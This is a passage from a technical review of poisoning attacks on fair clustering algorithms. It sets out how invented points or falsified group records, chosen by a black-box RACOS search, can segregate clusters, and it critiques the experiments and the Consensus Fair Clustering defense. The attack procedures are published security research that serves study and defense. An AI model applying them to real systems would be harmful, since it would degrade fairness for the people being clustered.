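An attacker who can falsify the group records of the added points can also get past the bounds. Bera and colleagues call a minimum share for each group in every cluster minority protection. Suppose each cluster in the rectangle must be at least 30 percent blue and at least 30 percent red. The attacker places 215 invented blue people on the top left corner and 215 invented red people on the bottom left corner, which pulls both centers to the left, as before. The top cluster now has 500 real red people and 215 invented blue ones, so it is just over 30 percent blue. The bottom cluster is likewise just over 30 percent red. Both clusters meet the bounds, so the algorithm reassigns no one, and the real people are completely segregated, with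 a balance of 0. In this example, the fairness bounds force the attacker to add 430 invented people instead of 12.

An attacker needs fewer invented points to isolate a smaller cluster. If blue people must make up at least a share q of each cluster, a cluster of R real red people and no real blue ones needs qR/(1 − q) invented blue members to pass. At q = 30 percent, 70 real red members need 30 invented blue ones, and 7 need 3. A small group of red people who already live apart from the rest would require the fewest invented points, since the geometry of the data already favors giving them their own cluster and the invented members only have to satisfy the bound. In a dataset of 1,000 people, 30 invented points amount to a budget of 3 percent.

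## Changing recorded group memberships

Chhabra and colleagues presented the other known attack on fair clustering algorithms at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2023. Their attacker changes the recorded protected group of some people already in the dataset, without adding invented people or changing anyone's coordinates.

### The attack step by step

The group records fall into two parts, G_A, which the attacker can change, and G_D, which the attacker cannot. The attack is the problem

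minimize φ(O, G_D) over G_A, where O = F(X, k, G_A ∪ G_D).

X holds the coordinates of all the points, F is the fair clustering algorithm, O is the cluster it assigns to each point, and φ is the fairness score (balance in the main attack). The algorithm uses the records the attacker controls, but the score leaves them out, so false groups in the dataset can lower the score only by changing which clusters honest people end up in.

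The attack runs as a loop:

1. The attacker proposes a group for every record in G_A.
2. The algorithm clusters all the points, using the proposed records together with the honest ones.
3. The attacker sets the controlled points aside, counts the honest members of each group in each cluster, and computes the balance.
4. A search method turns the scores so far into new proposals.
5. When the queries run out, the attacker keeps the proposal with the lowest balance.

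The attacker does not need to know how F works, but step 3 requires knowing how many honest members of each group were assigned to each cluster. An outsider would not usually learn those counts from a bank's customer segments.

### A search that needs no gradients

Many attacks on machine learning models follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input does the most damage. A black-box attacker has no gradient to follow, and a group record can't be changed by a small amount because it is either red or blue. Trying every combination is also infeasible. In Office-31, one of the datasets in the experiments, 15 percent of the 1,293 images is about 194 records, and with two groups there are about 10^58 ways to assign their groups.

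Chhabra and colleagues use RACOS, a search method from Yu, Qian and Hu's *Derivative-Free Optimization via Classification* (2016) that needs only the score of each candidate. For two groups, a candidate can be written as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per controlled record. RACOS first draws a batch of random strings and scores each one. Yu and colleagues used a batch of 100 throughout. RACOS then labels the best string good and the rest bad.

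Next, RACOS builds a region of strings that contains the good one and none of the bad ones. It picks a random position and fixes it to the good string's digit, which rules out every bad string with the other digit there. Each step removes about half of the remaining random strings, so seven or eight steps usually remove all 99. RACOS then keeps fixing positions until only a few are free, and draws its next candidate from the strings that are left. It builds a new random region for every candidate. In 5 percent of draws it ignores the region and picks from all possible strings, so that it doesn't keep searching the same area. After another 100 candidates it relabels and starts again.

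Yu and colleagues leave just one position free. With two groups, the region then contains only the best string so far in the batch and a copy of it with one record changed. The search therefore mostly changes one record at a time, with an occasional random jump. The procedure's name is short for randomized coordinate shrinking, but the procedure is much simpler than that suggests.

RACOS has a decent record on similar problems. Yu and colleagues tested it on splitting a dataset into two clusters, where a candidate solution is also one binary digit per point. It reached the lowest average objective value on four of five datasets. A genetic algorithm, the kind of search that Cinà and colleagues used against cluster quality, did slightly better on the fifth and was statistically level with RACOS on three. Using RACOS in particular probably matters less to the attack than using a search at all.

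Yu and colleagues also prove that this kind of search can get close to the optimum in a reasonable number of queries, but the proof covers only objectives whose score, near the minimum, rises steadily as more digits differ from the best string. Balance often doesn't, because a change outside the worst cluster may leave it unchanged, and many different strings can share the lowest value. The attack is therefore not guaranteed to find the most damaging records, and a better search might do more harm than the published figures show.

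Randomized targets such as Harb and Lam's fair k-center algorithm pose a smaller problem. The same records can score differently on two runs, so a search that keeps the lowest score may keep one that was low only by chance.

### Why the guarantee holds on the records and fails for the people

Under attack, a fair clustering algorithm can keep its guarantee on the records to the letter, and it does so by moving honest people.

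Suppose 400 people live in two distant towns, West and East, each with 100 red and 100 blue residents. The algorithm forms two clusters and must keep each exactly half red and half blue. With true records, each town is its own cluster. The attacker controls 60 records (15 percent), those of 15 red and 15 blue people in each town, and lists all 30 people in West as red and all 30 in East as blue. This changes only 30 records and keeps the totals at 200 red and 200 blue, so checking the overall proportions would not reveal the attack.

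West now has 115 red records and 85 blue ones, and East has the reverse. To even out the colors, the algorithm has to assign at least 30 people to the center in the other town, for instance 15 with red records from West and 15 with blue records from East. Suppose the honest residents live on the sides of the towns that face each other, so moving them adds the least distance. Each cluster then contains exactly 100 red and 100 blue records, but West's cluster has 70 red and 100 blue honest members, and East's has 100 red and 70 blue. The balance among honest people has fallen from 1 to 0.82.

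The harm remains when the controlled people are included in the count. By everyone's true group, West's cluster has 85 red members and 115 blue.

When a cluster has equal numbers of red and blue records, any surplus of red among the controlled records means an equal surplus of blue among the honest people. West's cluster contains 30 controlled people with red records, so it has 30 more honest blue members than honest red ones.

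Chhabra and colleagues illustrate the attack on 20 points in two groups and two clusters, where the attacker controls 6 of the points. Before the attack, each cluster has equal numbers of honest points from each group, for a balance of 1 and an entropy score of 0.693. Afterwards, one cluster has 4 honest points, split 1 to 3 between the groups, and the other has 10, split 6 to 4. Each group makes up half of the 14 honest points overall, but one group makes up only a quarter of the smaller cluster, so the balance falls to 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The larger cluster on its own would score 0.8.

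The entropy score falls only to 0.617, the average of the two groups' contributions across the two clusters, which are 0.653 and 0.582. The same event halves the balance but lowers the entropy score by 11 percent. If the algorithm kept the records exactly even, the small cluster must also contain two more controlled points with the scarcer group's label than with the other group's, and the large cluster must contain two more with the other group's label. Four of the six controlled points are enough for that, and the remaining two can cancel each other out.

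False records can also have the opposite effect, so that the algorithm moves no one. Suppose 100 red people live in West and 100 blue people live in East, and each group must make up at least 15 percent of every cluster. With true records, the algorithm must send 15 people each way, and the balance is 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. An attacker who controls 15 people in each town can list the red ones as blue and the blue ones as red. Each town then has 85 records of one group and 15 of the other, which meets the bound, so the algorithm moves no one. The honest people remain completely segregated, with a balance of 0.

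In that case the clusters fit the data better than they did before the attack, since no one has to join a distant center. This is probably why quality scores sometimes rose in the experiments. Fairness normally lowers quality somewhat, and false records can prevent that loss.

Controlling 15 percent of a cluster also has different effects in the two examples. If the cluster must be exactly half and half, the balance of its honest members can't fall below about 0.82. If the bound requires only a 15 percent share, the controlled records can meet it alone, and the cluster may contain no honest members of that group. An operator who sets loose bounds to preserve clustering quality therefore lets the attacker make the honest members less balanced.

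### Results on four image datasets

Chhabra and colleagues attacked scalable fairlet decomposition (SFD), the fair k-center algorithm (KFC) and fair spectral clustering (FSC) on four datasets.

- MNIST-USPS combines handwritten digits from two collections.
- Office-31 contains photographs of objects in 31 categories.
- DIGITS is another set of handwritten digits.
- Yale is a set of photographs of faces.

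The "protected groups" in these datasets are sources of images or lighting conditions, not groups of people, even for the faces in Yale. Researchers in fair clustering often use such data because it comes with known classes against which to check quality, but it is an awkward stand-in for data grouped by sex or age. Digits from two collections may differ in every coordinate, whereas a person's sex may barely show in a bank's records, and the link between group and coordinates determines how difficult it is for a fair algorithm to mix the groups. The size of the damage on images is therefore a poor guide to its size for borrowers or students. *Reproducing "Robust Fair Clustering"*, by Ponticelli, Loos and colleagues, filled part of this gap with face images grouped by real traits, student data and the Dutch census.

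The clearest result is for SFD on Office-31 with 15 percent of the records under attack. The balance of the honest points fell from 0.484 to 0.062, a loss of 87 percent, while normalized mutual information with the known object categories fell from 0.801 to 0.768, or about 4 percent.

With 1,293 images in 31 clusters, the average cluster has about 42 images, of which about 35 are honest when the attacker controls 15 percent. If a group forms half of the data, a cluster of that size should contain about 17 of the group's honest images, but at a balance of 0.062 it contains about one.

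That is far below the floor of 0.82 for evenly split clusters, partly because SFD guarantees a minimum ratio between the groups instead of exact proportions. A few controlled records can therefore meet a good part of the requirement. The clusters are also small, so one with more than its share of controlled points has few other points to offset the imbalance. One such cluster is enough to produce a low score, so a drop from 0.484 to 0.062 could reflect widespread segregation or a single bad cluster among 30, with the others hardly changed.

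The starting value of 0.484 means that some group already had less than half of its proportional share in some cluster before the attack changed any records, so the guarantee that the attack removed was modest.

Chhabra and colleagues concluded that all three algorithms are highly susceptible to the attack, and Ponticelli and colleagues confirmed this when they reran the experiments. However, susceptibility means something different for each algorithm, because only SFD's fairness guarantee is firm. Some of the unfairness in any given KFC run comes from the algorithm itself, and FSC sometimes starts with little balance for an attack to remove. Percentage losses therefore can't be compared across the algorithms without the starting values.

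### Who could change the records

Chhabra and colleagues imagine a case where the protected groups are age bands and an attacker gains control over some people's records through social engineering (tricking people into giving access or false information) or a security flaw. Either method could plausibly work for a handful of records, but 15% of the records in a large system is a lot. It would be about 370,000 of the nearly 2.5 million records that Mantuano and colleagues clustered. An attacker who could change that many records in a bank's database could presumably do more serious harm than unbalancing its customer segments.

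Recorded group memberships are easiest to corrupt where nobody checks them. A lender can check a stated age against an identity document but has nothing comparable for ethnicity. Where a model guesses the group, an attacker might be able to change the record without entering the database, by changing the model's inputs. Such a model can also make mistakes without an attacker, and Duppala and colleagues note that these may fall mostly in one region of the data, for example where the model had few training examples.

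The attack also requires many queries. A company that re-clusters its customers every quarter gives an attacker only four queries a year, while RACOS in its standard setting uses 100 before it makes its first informed guess. The attack is therefore realistic mainly for someone who can run it offline, with a copy of the data and the same algorithm or a similar one. Chan and Tong do something like this against classifiers, crafting their poisoned data on a surrogate model that stands in for the real target. Nobody seems to have tested whether false records tuned against one fair clustering algorithm also work against another. If they do, the limit on queries to the real system matters much less.

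Duppala and colleagues object to another part of the threat model. The attacker can change only a fixed subset of the records, and Chhabra and colleagues never explain where that subset comes from. In their experiments, Chhabra and colleagues choose it at random, including each point with a probability of 0.15. Duppala and colleagues show that such a draw is very unlikely to select points from only one part of the data. In their example of 160 points, each is included with a probability of 0.1, so the attacker controls 16 on average. The chance that all the controlled points fall in one particular half is about 0.0002, which matches 0.9 to the power of 80, the probability that the draw selects no points from the other half.

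Real errors and attackers are often concentrated in this way. Someone who breaks into one branch office gets the records of people who live near each other and probably resemble each other in other respects. Suppose the algorithm keeps a cluster of 40 people at 20 red and 20 blue, according to their records. To remove every honest red member, the attacker needs to control 20 people with red records in that cluster. A random draw of 15 percent would put about six controlled people there, leaving about 14 honest red members. An attacker with the same total budget who controls 20 people in that neighborhood could remove every honest red member, provided the algorithm leaves those 20 people where they are.

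The objection is right about the threat model, but it doesn't weaken the finding that fair algorithms are vulnerable. If anything, random subsets probably understate what a well-placed attacker could do. The objection is more damaging to claims that a defense is safe. A defense that works when the false records are scattered evenly may fail when they are all in one cluster, and experiments with random subsets would almost never reveal this. Duppala and colleagues address the problem by bounding how many records may be wrong and allowing the errors to be anywhere.

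The random draw is, however, a reasonable model of an attacker who can't choose which records to control, such as one running a phishing campaign that catches whoever clicks. Chhabra and colleagues' figures then measure the damage from a haphazard set of records used as well as the search allows. That seems sensible to measure, though they didn't argue for it.

No new attack on the fairness of clustering appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest are Chan and Tong's attack on classifiers and a backdoor attack by Zhou and colleagues that targets cluster quality. Attacks on fairness remain possible because newer fair methods still rely on recorded group memberships. *FairPGT* (2026), which clusters the nodes of a network, such as the users of a social media site, needs the protected attribute of every node it trains on and lists this among its limitations.

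## How much fairness damage a small poison budget buys

In the two-town example, an attacker who controlled 15 percent of the records lowered the balance from 1 to 0.82. On Office-31, the same budget reduced the balance of scalable fairlet decomposition (SFD) by 87 percent. The gap comes partly from the way balance works and partly from the algorithms, which can lose half their balance when someone changes a few records at random.

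### How many clusters an attack reaches

Balance depends only on the worst cluster, so it doesn't show how many clusters an attack has damaged. The entropy score sums over all clusters, so the size of its drop gives a rough count. With two groups, a cluster split 50–50 contributes half of ln 2, or 0.347. A 40–60 split contributes 0.337, and a cluster with only one group contributes nothing. When Chhabra and colleagues attacked SFD on Office-31, the entropy score fell from 10.01 to 9.675, a drop of 0.335, which is about what one of the 31 clusters contributes. A drift from 50–50 to 40–60 in all 31 clusters would have lowered the score about as much, but the balance of 0.062 points to one bad cluster. At that balance, a group that is half the data makes up about 3 percent of the worst cluster. If that cluster started out evenly split, it alone lost about 0.28. So the attack probably segregated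 one cluster in 31 and left the others about as mixed as before.

The damage was much wider on MNIST-USPS, where SFD's entropy score fell from 3.070 to 1.621. Each cluster can contribute at most 0.347 to the score, so the attack must have affected at least five clusters in this ten-digit dataset. The two attacks look similar when measured by balance, which fell by 87 and 100 percent.

Averages hide this difference. Chhabra and colleagues report an average loss of more than 85 percent in balance and more than 10 percent in entropy on these two datasets. The entropy average is 11.8 percent, but it drops to 4.8 percent if SFD on MNIST-USPS is excluded.

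When the groups differ in size, the entropy score can rise as segregation gets worse, because it is highest when the groups have equal shares of each cluster, not shares proportional to their size. Suppose 800 red and 200 blue people form one cluster of 600 and four of 100, each 80 percent red. The balance is 1 and the entropy score is 1.25. If an attack makes the large cluster entirely red and leaves each small one with 50 red and 50 blue people, the balance falls to 0. The entropy score rises to 1.39, because the small clusters now have equal shares and each counts as much as the large one.

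The two scores also diverged in the experiments. An attack on SFD using 3.75 percent of the MNIST-USPS records lowered the balance by 12 percent but raised the entropy score by 1 percent. Ponticelli and colleagues therefore attacked each score separately and measured the effect on the other. In *Reproducibility Study of "Robust Fair Clustering"*, Skylitsis, Feng and colleagues tried other targets, including balance and entropy combined, and found only marginal gains over the original attack.

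### What the theory predicts

Chhabra and colleagues prove one result about the record attack, Theorem D.1, for a case that can be worked by hand. The data are n points in two well-separated clusters of equal size, each half red and half blue. The algorithm is the original fairlet method of Chierichetti and colleagues, which must keep each cluster exactly half red and half blue. The attacker controls A points, with A/4 of each color in each cluster.

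With n = 100 and A = 20, each cluster has 25 red and 25 blue members, and the attacker controls five of each color in each cluster. The honest members of each cluster therefore split 20–20, and their balance is 1. As in the two-town example, the attacker relabels five red points in the first cluster as blue and five blue points in the second as red. The first cluster then has 20 red and 30 blue records, so the algorithm evens them out by swapping five honest blue points from the first cluster for five honest red ones from the second. This leaves the first cluster with 25 red and 15 blue honest members, so the balance is 0.375/0.5, or 0.75.

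In general, the scarcer group keeps n/4 − A/2 honest members in a cluster with n/2 − A/2 honest members. Dividing that share by one half gives

balance = (n − 2A)/(n − A) = 1 − A/(n − A).

The formula gives 0.82 for A = 15, as in the two towns, and 0.96 for A = 3.75 percent of the data. An attacker would need about 48 percent of the records to reach the 0.062 measured on Office-31.

The theorem assumes that the controlled points stay in their original clusters, which the attacker can't ensure. The proof also assumes that both clusters keep their size, which the fairlet method doesn't guarantee. In the example, ten blue records in the first cluster have no red partner there and must pair with ten red records in the second. If all ten pairs end up in the second cluster, the first keeps 20 honest red members and 10 honest blue ones, and the balance falls to 0.67. So 0.75 is not the worst possible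 result, even in this ideal case.

The theorem predicts a gradual loss of balance, reaching 18 percent when the poison budget is 15 percent of the records. The measured losses were larger. In the experiments with that budget, the seven combinations of algorithm and dataset that had an average balance above 0 before the attack lost between 52 and 100 percent of it.

On Office-31, SFD's small clusters and loose ratio account for much of the difference. A random draw of 15 percent selects about six images from an average cluster of 42, but about 11 from the most affected of the 31 clusters. That uneven draw alone lowers the floor for an exact half-and-half rule from 0.82 to about 0.65. SFD's minimum ratio was 2 to 5, so a cluster of 42 needs only 12 records from the scarcer group. If all 11 controlled records carry that group's label, the cluster needs only one honest member of the group among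 its 31 honest images. With groups of equal size overall, that is a balance of 0.065. The close match to the measured 0.062 is partly luck, since the algorithm also moves points between clusters, but the estimate suggests that a loose ratio and an uneven draw are enough to produce the damage.

### A quarter of the budget

Chhabra and colleagues repeated the attack, changing only 3.75 percent of the records. The table shows the average balance of the honest points over ten runs under the attack and under random changes to the same number of records.

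| Algorithm and dataset | Before | Attack, 3.75% | Random, 3.75% | Attack, 15% | Random, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFD, Office-31 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.250 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SFD, MNIST-USPS | 0.286 | 0.252 | 0.425 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair spectral (FSC), Office-31 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Fair spectral (FSC), MNIST-USPS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair k-center (KFC), Office-31 | 0.250 | 0.052 | 0.170 | 0.057 | 0.194 |
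| Fair k-center (KFC), MNIST-USPS | 0.730 | 0.225 | 0.414 | 0.352 | 0.608 |

On Office-31, the small budget reduced SFD's balance by 86 percent and the large one by 87 percent. The estimate above fails at the small budget. With 3.75 percent of the records controlled, even the worst-hit cluster of 42 images would have about five controlled ones, which leaves at least seven honest members of the scarcer group and a balance of about 0.38. The cluster that collapsed was therefore probably much smaller than average. At a ratio of 2 to 5, the bundles that SFD builds hold at most seven points, and a cluster made of a single bundle may contain only two points of one color. If the attacker controls both, the cluster may have no honest members of that group. This could happen with about 48 controlled images, and once it has, the other 146 in the larger budget can't lower the balance much more.

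KFC on MNIST-USPS lost 69 percent of its balance under the small budget but only 52 percent under the large one. An attacker with more records could always leave the extra ones truthful, so a bigger budget should never do less harm, apart from the effect of a slight change in which points count as honest. The reversal is probably noise, though the search may do worse when it has more records to set. Balance varied across runs with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so an average over ten runs is uncertain by about 0.1 and the difference between two such averages by about 0.13. The two averages here, 0.225 and 0.352, differ by about that much.

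The size of the poison budget clearly mattered only for SFD on MNIST-USPS. SFD lost an eighth of its balance at a 3.75 percent budget and all of it at 15 percent, but random changes at 15 percent also reduced its balance to 0.

### How much of the fall is the attack

The random baseline assigns each controlled record a group at random. With two groups, about half of these records keep their true value by chance, so controlling 3.75 percent of Office-31's 1,293 records gives about 24 of them a false group. These random errors cut SFD's balance by 48 percent, and the baseline at 15 percent cut it by 56 percent. The attack always did at least as much damage as the random changes, but on SFD they caused a large part of the damage by themselves.

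Random changes sometimes improved balance, raising it by 48 percent for SFD on MNIST-USPS at the small budget and by 111 percent for FSC on Office-31 at the large one. The FSC increase probably reflects just one more run with nonzero balance. FSC's starting balance averaged 0.041 with a standard deviation of 0.122, which fits nine runs at 0 and one at about 0.41. After the random changes, the average was 0.086 and the standard deviation 0.172, which fits eight runs at 0 and two at 0.43. If so, the attack's 100 percent reduction for FSC means that the only run with nonzero balance fell to 0.

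Part of the random damage probably comes from how Chhabra and colleagues set up the experiments. They chose the controlled records so that the balance before the attack was reasonably high, and where necessary they tuned the algorithms' settings for balance, so that an attack could lower it. Selecting for high balance makes a later drop more likely. Suppose an algorithm's balance is 0.5 or 0.1 with equal chance, depending on trivial details of the input. If an experimenter picks an input that gives 0.5 and then changes a few records in a way unrelated to fairness, the balance drops to 0.3 on average, a loss of 40 percent without any attack.

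In the same example, a search that tries 100 random changes and keeps the worst result will almost certainly find 0.1 and report an 80 percent loss, without learning which records matter. The random baseline gets only one try, so a tougher baseline, the worst result from an equal number of random changes, would show whether the search adds anything. An attacker who can query the system does get many tries, so the harm is real if the algorithm returns the same clusters when the operator runs it. A randomized algorithm such as KFC may return different ones.

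Chhabra and colleagues report a 100 percent fall in balance for five of the twelve combinations of algorithm and dataset in which the balance was already 0 before the attack. These are FSC on MNIST-USPS and DIGITS, and all three algorithms on Yale. For FSC on MNIST-USPS, one of their tables lists the change from 0 to 0 as a 100 percent fall under the attack but as no change under random records. In their 2021 work on added points, they left such entries blank because there was no reason to attack.

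SFD's result on DIGITS has a different problem. Chhabra and colleagues set the minimum ratio to 1 to 5 on this dataset, so the scarcer group should make up at least a sixth of every cluster. But the entropy score was exactly 0 after both the attack and random changes, which means that no cluster had honest points from both groups. The controlled records would then have to supply that sixth in every cluster, but they make up only 15 percent of the data. Even before the attack, the balance was only 0.021, far below the minimum ratio. The implementation probably didn't enforce the ratio on this dataset, in which case the collapse is no evidence against the guarantee.

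Chhabra and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether the attack differs from random changes. On Office-31 the difference was significant for all three algorithms and both scores (p < 0.01). On MNIST-USPS it was significant only for the entropy score of FSC. They attributed the other results to scores quickly reaching the same value under both treatments. That explanation fits SFD, whose balance goes to 0 either way, but not KFC, whose balance was 0.352 under the attack and 0.608 under random changes.

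The test is also weaker than it looks from the p-values. If it had compared ten runs on each side, the largest gap would be a multiple of 0.1, but every published value is a multiple of 1/9. Budgets from 0 to 30 percent in steps of 3.75 make nine levels, so the test probably compared the average scores at each budget. In that case, it measures whether the attack beats random changes across budgets, which it does on Office-31, but not how reliably it does so from run to run.

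Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge the volatility and attribute it to the fair algorithms, but not all fair clustering is this volatile. Kim and colleagues ran their alignment method from five random sets of starting centers on Adult, Bank and Census, and the standard deviation of the balance was less than 1 percent of its average, about the same as for ordinary k-means. The figure was 27 percent for SFD on Office-31 and 34 percent for KFC on MNIST-USPS. The census and bank datasets are far larger than Office-31, which may account for much of the difference. Skylitsis and colleagues rated the claim that the attack degrades all three algorithms as only partially reproduced, which is unsurprising given variation this large.

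### Near-ties between clusterings

Changing a few records can cause a large jump if two very different clusterings have almost the same cost. The rectangle with W = 1.01, where 12 added points segregate everyone, is one example. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, by Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, gives another. Data lie evenly along two stretches of a line, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and the algorithm must form three clusters, so it has to split one stretch in two. If the stretches have equal weight, splitting either one is optimal. If one is slightly heavier, the best clustering splits that one.

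If the people in this example belong to groups, the tie affects fairness. Suppose 498 people live on the left stretch, with the red ones between 0 and 2 and the blue ones between 2 and 4, and 500 people live on the right, where red and blue mix evenly. K-median splits the right stretch, so all three clusters are half red and half blue, and the balance is 1. An attacker then adds four people, spread evenly over the left stretch. The left now has more people, so k-median splits it instead, into an all-red and an all-blue cluster, and the balance falls to 0. The attacker added 0.4 percent more people, and the total distance hardly changed.

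The theory of clustering stability gives conditions for such jumps. Ben-David and colleagues cluster two independent samples from the same source and ask how likely the two clusterings are to disagree about whether a random pair of points belongs together. That probability goes to 0 as the samples grow if the source has a unique best clustering, but not if the source has a symmetry that turns each best clustering into a different one. Simon (2007), in *Stability of Clustering*, reports that k-means is stable if and only if there is one best clustering.

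Rakhlin and Caponnetto's *Stability of K-Means Clustering* shows that when several clusterings tie for best, changing far fewer than √n of n points leaves the result almost the same, while changing on the order of √n points can flip it. In their example, each point is equally likely to be at either of two locations, and a single center goes to the location with more points. With 10,000 points, one location typically leads by about 80, so moving about 40 points moves the center. For such ties, the poison budget needed shrinks as a percentage of the data as the dataset grows, from 0.4 percent at 10,000 points to 0.04 percent at a million.

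Exact ties are rare because they usually need a symmetry, and Ben-David and colleagues doubt that most real datasets are perfectly symmetric. But a finite dataset isn't enough to distinguish a tie from a near-tie, and a near-tie is enough for an attacker. Points near the cluster boundaries matter even when the best clustering is unique. Ben-David (2008) proves an upper bound on instability that depends on how much of the data lies in a thin band around those boundaries. The paper also shows that, without strong assumptions about the source, there is no guarantee on how far the stability measured on a finite sample is from the true stability. An operator therefore can't certify from one dataset that its clusters are safe from such jumps.

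These results concern ordinary clustering. A fair algorithm may have near-ties of its own, for instance when moving either of two sets of people would meet a share bound and worsen the clustering objective by about the same amount. *Individual Fairness in Hierarchical Clustering* (2026) reports a similar threshold for a different kind of fairness, which requires an algorithm to treat close neighbors alike. The experiment changed the distances between points by up to ε and measured how much slack the fairness rule then needed. The slack did not change up to ε = 0.0033. It rose by 0.5 at 0.0044, by 1 at 0.0056 and by 5.5 at 0.01, because some points then had different nearest neighbors.

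Researchers also measure stability by average sensitivity, the typical change in an algorithm's output after a small change to its input. *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* (2025) distinguishes this from differential privacy, which limits the worst case, and explains that an algorithm can do well on average but badly in the worst case. An attacker looks for the worst case, so low average sensitivity would offer little protection. SFD did badly on Office-31 even on average, losing about half its balance to about 24 false records that no attacker had chosen.

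## Consensus clustering as a defense

Chhabra and colleagues published a defense, Consensus Fair Clustering (CFC), together with their record attack. CFC clusters the data many times with ordinary k-means, then trains a small neural network to combine the results into one fair clustering. They hope that combining many rough clusterings gives a steadier result than any single one.

They call a fair clustering algorithm robust if an attack changes the fairness score of the honest points only marginally, or raises it. They don't quantify "marginally", and the definition covers only the change in fairness, not its level. Ordinary k-means doesn't use group records, so it is perfectly robust by this definition even when its clusters are completely segregated. Fair spectral clustering (FSC) also qualifies on MNIST-USPS, where its balance was 0 both before and after the attack. This kind of robustness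 is useful only if the balance was decent before the attack.

### Stage one: counting shared clusters

CFC makes 100 random selections of points or features, which together cover the whole dataset, and runs k-means on each. For every pair of points u and v it then counts

S_uv = Σ δ(π_i(u), π_i(v)), summed over the 100 clusterings,

where π_i(u) is the cluster of u in clustering i, and δ is 1 if the two clusters are the same and 0 otherwise. Two photographs that land together in 90 of the 100 clusterings get an entry of 90. The matrix S describes a network in which a heavy link joins points that k-means usually groups together.

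K-means uses only coordinates, so a record attack cannot change S. This is the best argument for CFC, and it needs no experiment. Chhabra and colleagues argue instead that poisoned points are a small part of the data and so rarely enter a random subset. That argument is irrelevant to a record attack, because a person with a false age band still has true coordinates and does not distort the k-means result.

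The argument would matter for added points, but a random subset contains on average the same share of them as the full dataset. Take the rectangle with W = 1.01 and 250 people at each corner, red at the top and blue at the bottom. K-means returns the fair left/right split because its sum of squared distances is 250, compared with 255 for the segregated top/bottom split. Adding six invented people at the middle of the top edge and six at the middle of the bottom edge raises the sum for the fair split to about 256 and leaves the other at 255, so k-means separates red from blue. A random half of the data would contain about six of the twelve, but the number would vary, so some subsets would give the fair split and others the segregated one. S would then reflect a mix of the two splits, whereas a single run of k-means on the full data switches entirely to the segregated one. That might well help,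 but Chhabra and colleagues did not test CFC against added points.

They compared stage one before and after the record attack on Office-31. The average balance of the 100 clusterings rose from 0.30 to 0.35, and the balance at the 20th percentile rose from 0 to 0.14. They read this as a sign that stage one weakens the attack. But k-means doesn't use the altered records, so the rise must come from new random draws or from scoring the clusterings against those records. The matrix S also changed slightly, with a difference of 19.3 in norm. If its entries are stored as fractions of the 100 clusterings, a typical entry moved by about 1.5 percentage points, which a new set of random subsets could plausibly produce.

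### Stage two: three losses

The network maps each point's coordinates to new coordinates Z. Training minimizes L_c + αL_f + βL_p, where α and β are weights the operator chooses.

The contrastive loss L_c places points close together in Z if k-means often grouped them:

L_c = −(1/n) Σ_i log [ Σ_a γ_ia exp(sim(Z_i, Z_a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(sim(Z_i, Z_b)/τ) ],

where a and b run over all points except i. Here sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant set to 2, and γ is the matrix S raised to a power R. With R = 1, only direct companions count, and with R = 2, companions of companions do too. Suppose a point has one companion with γ = 1 and one stranger with γ = 0. If its representation points the same way as the companion's and the opposite way from the stranger's, its loss is 0.31. If the two are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Group records play no part in this loss.

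The fair clustering loss L_f starts from soft assignments. The network keeps a center c_k for each cluster and gives point x a share p_xk of cluster k in proportion to 1/(1 + |z_x − c_k|²). A point at distance 1 from one center and 2 from another gets shares of 0.71 and 0.29. The loss compares these with target shares q:

L_f = Σ p_xk log(p_xk / q_xk), with q_xk proportional to p_xk² / (the total share of cluster k held by x's group).

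Squaring makes a confident assignment more confident, and dividing by the group's total lowers the target for a cluster that already holds many members of that group. If x is blue and the blue points are spread evenly over the two clusters, the target for its nearer cluster is 0.86. If that cluster already holds 80 percent of the blue total, the target is 0.61, and training moves x toward the other cluster.

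Despite its name, this loss doesn't rule out segregation. Suppose every red point has a share of 0.99 in one cluster and every blue point has 0.99 in the other. Dividing by the group's total exactly cancels the squaring, so q equals p and the loss is 0. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the loss can drive the network to give every point the same representation.

They prevent this with the structural preservation loss, taken from earlier work on fair clustering with neural networks:

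L_p = Σ_g ‖P_g P_gᵀ − J_g J_gᵀ‖²,

where P_g holds the soft assignments of the members of group g, and J_g holds their clusters according to some other fair clustering algorithm. The products are the matrices that Biggio and colleagues used to compare clusterings, with an entry for each pair of points. If the reference algorithm splits the red points evenly between two clusters, a network that puts them all in one cluster gets half the red pairs wrong. So L_p is what spreads each group over the clusters.

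It doesn't fully control how the groups are combined, because it compares only pairs within a group. If the reference puts 60 percent of each group in one cluster and 40 percent in the other, the network could join the larger part of the red group to the smaller part of the blue group without penalty. With 100 people in each group, the balance would then be 0.8 rather than 1.

By default, J comes from scalable fairlet decomposition (SFD), the algorithm that lost 87 percent of its balance on Office-31 under the attack. An operator whose records are poisoned can compute J only from those records, so false records can affect CFC through both L_f and J.

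The two-town example suggests why CFC would resist these attacks. There, the false records forced an algorithm with exact bounds to move 30 people between West and East. A reference clustering computed from the same records would pull CFC toward the same move, but in stage one k-means would almost never have put a West resident together with an East resident, so the contrastive loss pulls the other way. The geometry can outweigh fairness in CFC because fairness is only one of several penalties, whereas an algorithm with firm bounds has to meet them however far people must travel. Unfortunately, the geometry can also outweigh fairness when the records are true and the towns really are segregated.

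### Results at 15 percent

Chhabra and colleagues tested CFC on the same four image datasets as the attack, with the attacker controlling 15 percent of the records. The table gives the average balance of the honest points over ten runs. The last column is the highest average among SFD, FSC and the fair k-center algorithm (KFC) under the attack.

| Dataset | CFC before | CFC, attack | CFC, random changes | Best other algorithm, attack |
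|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.580 | 0.062 |
| MNIST-USPS | 0.442 | 0.373 | 0.298 | 0.352 |
| DIGITS | 0.145 | 0.266 | 0.252 | 0.188 |
| Yale | 0.176 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0 |

CFC clearly succeeded on Office-31, where it lost less than 1 percent of its balance while the other three algorithms fell almost to 0. On MNIST-USPS it lost 16 percent, which Chhabra and colleagues call marginal. On Yale it lost 73 percent, a large loss, though the other three algorithms had a balance of 0 there even without an attack.

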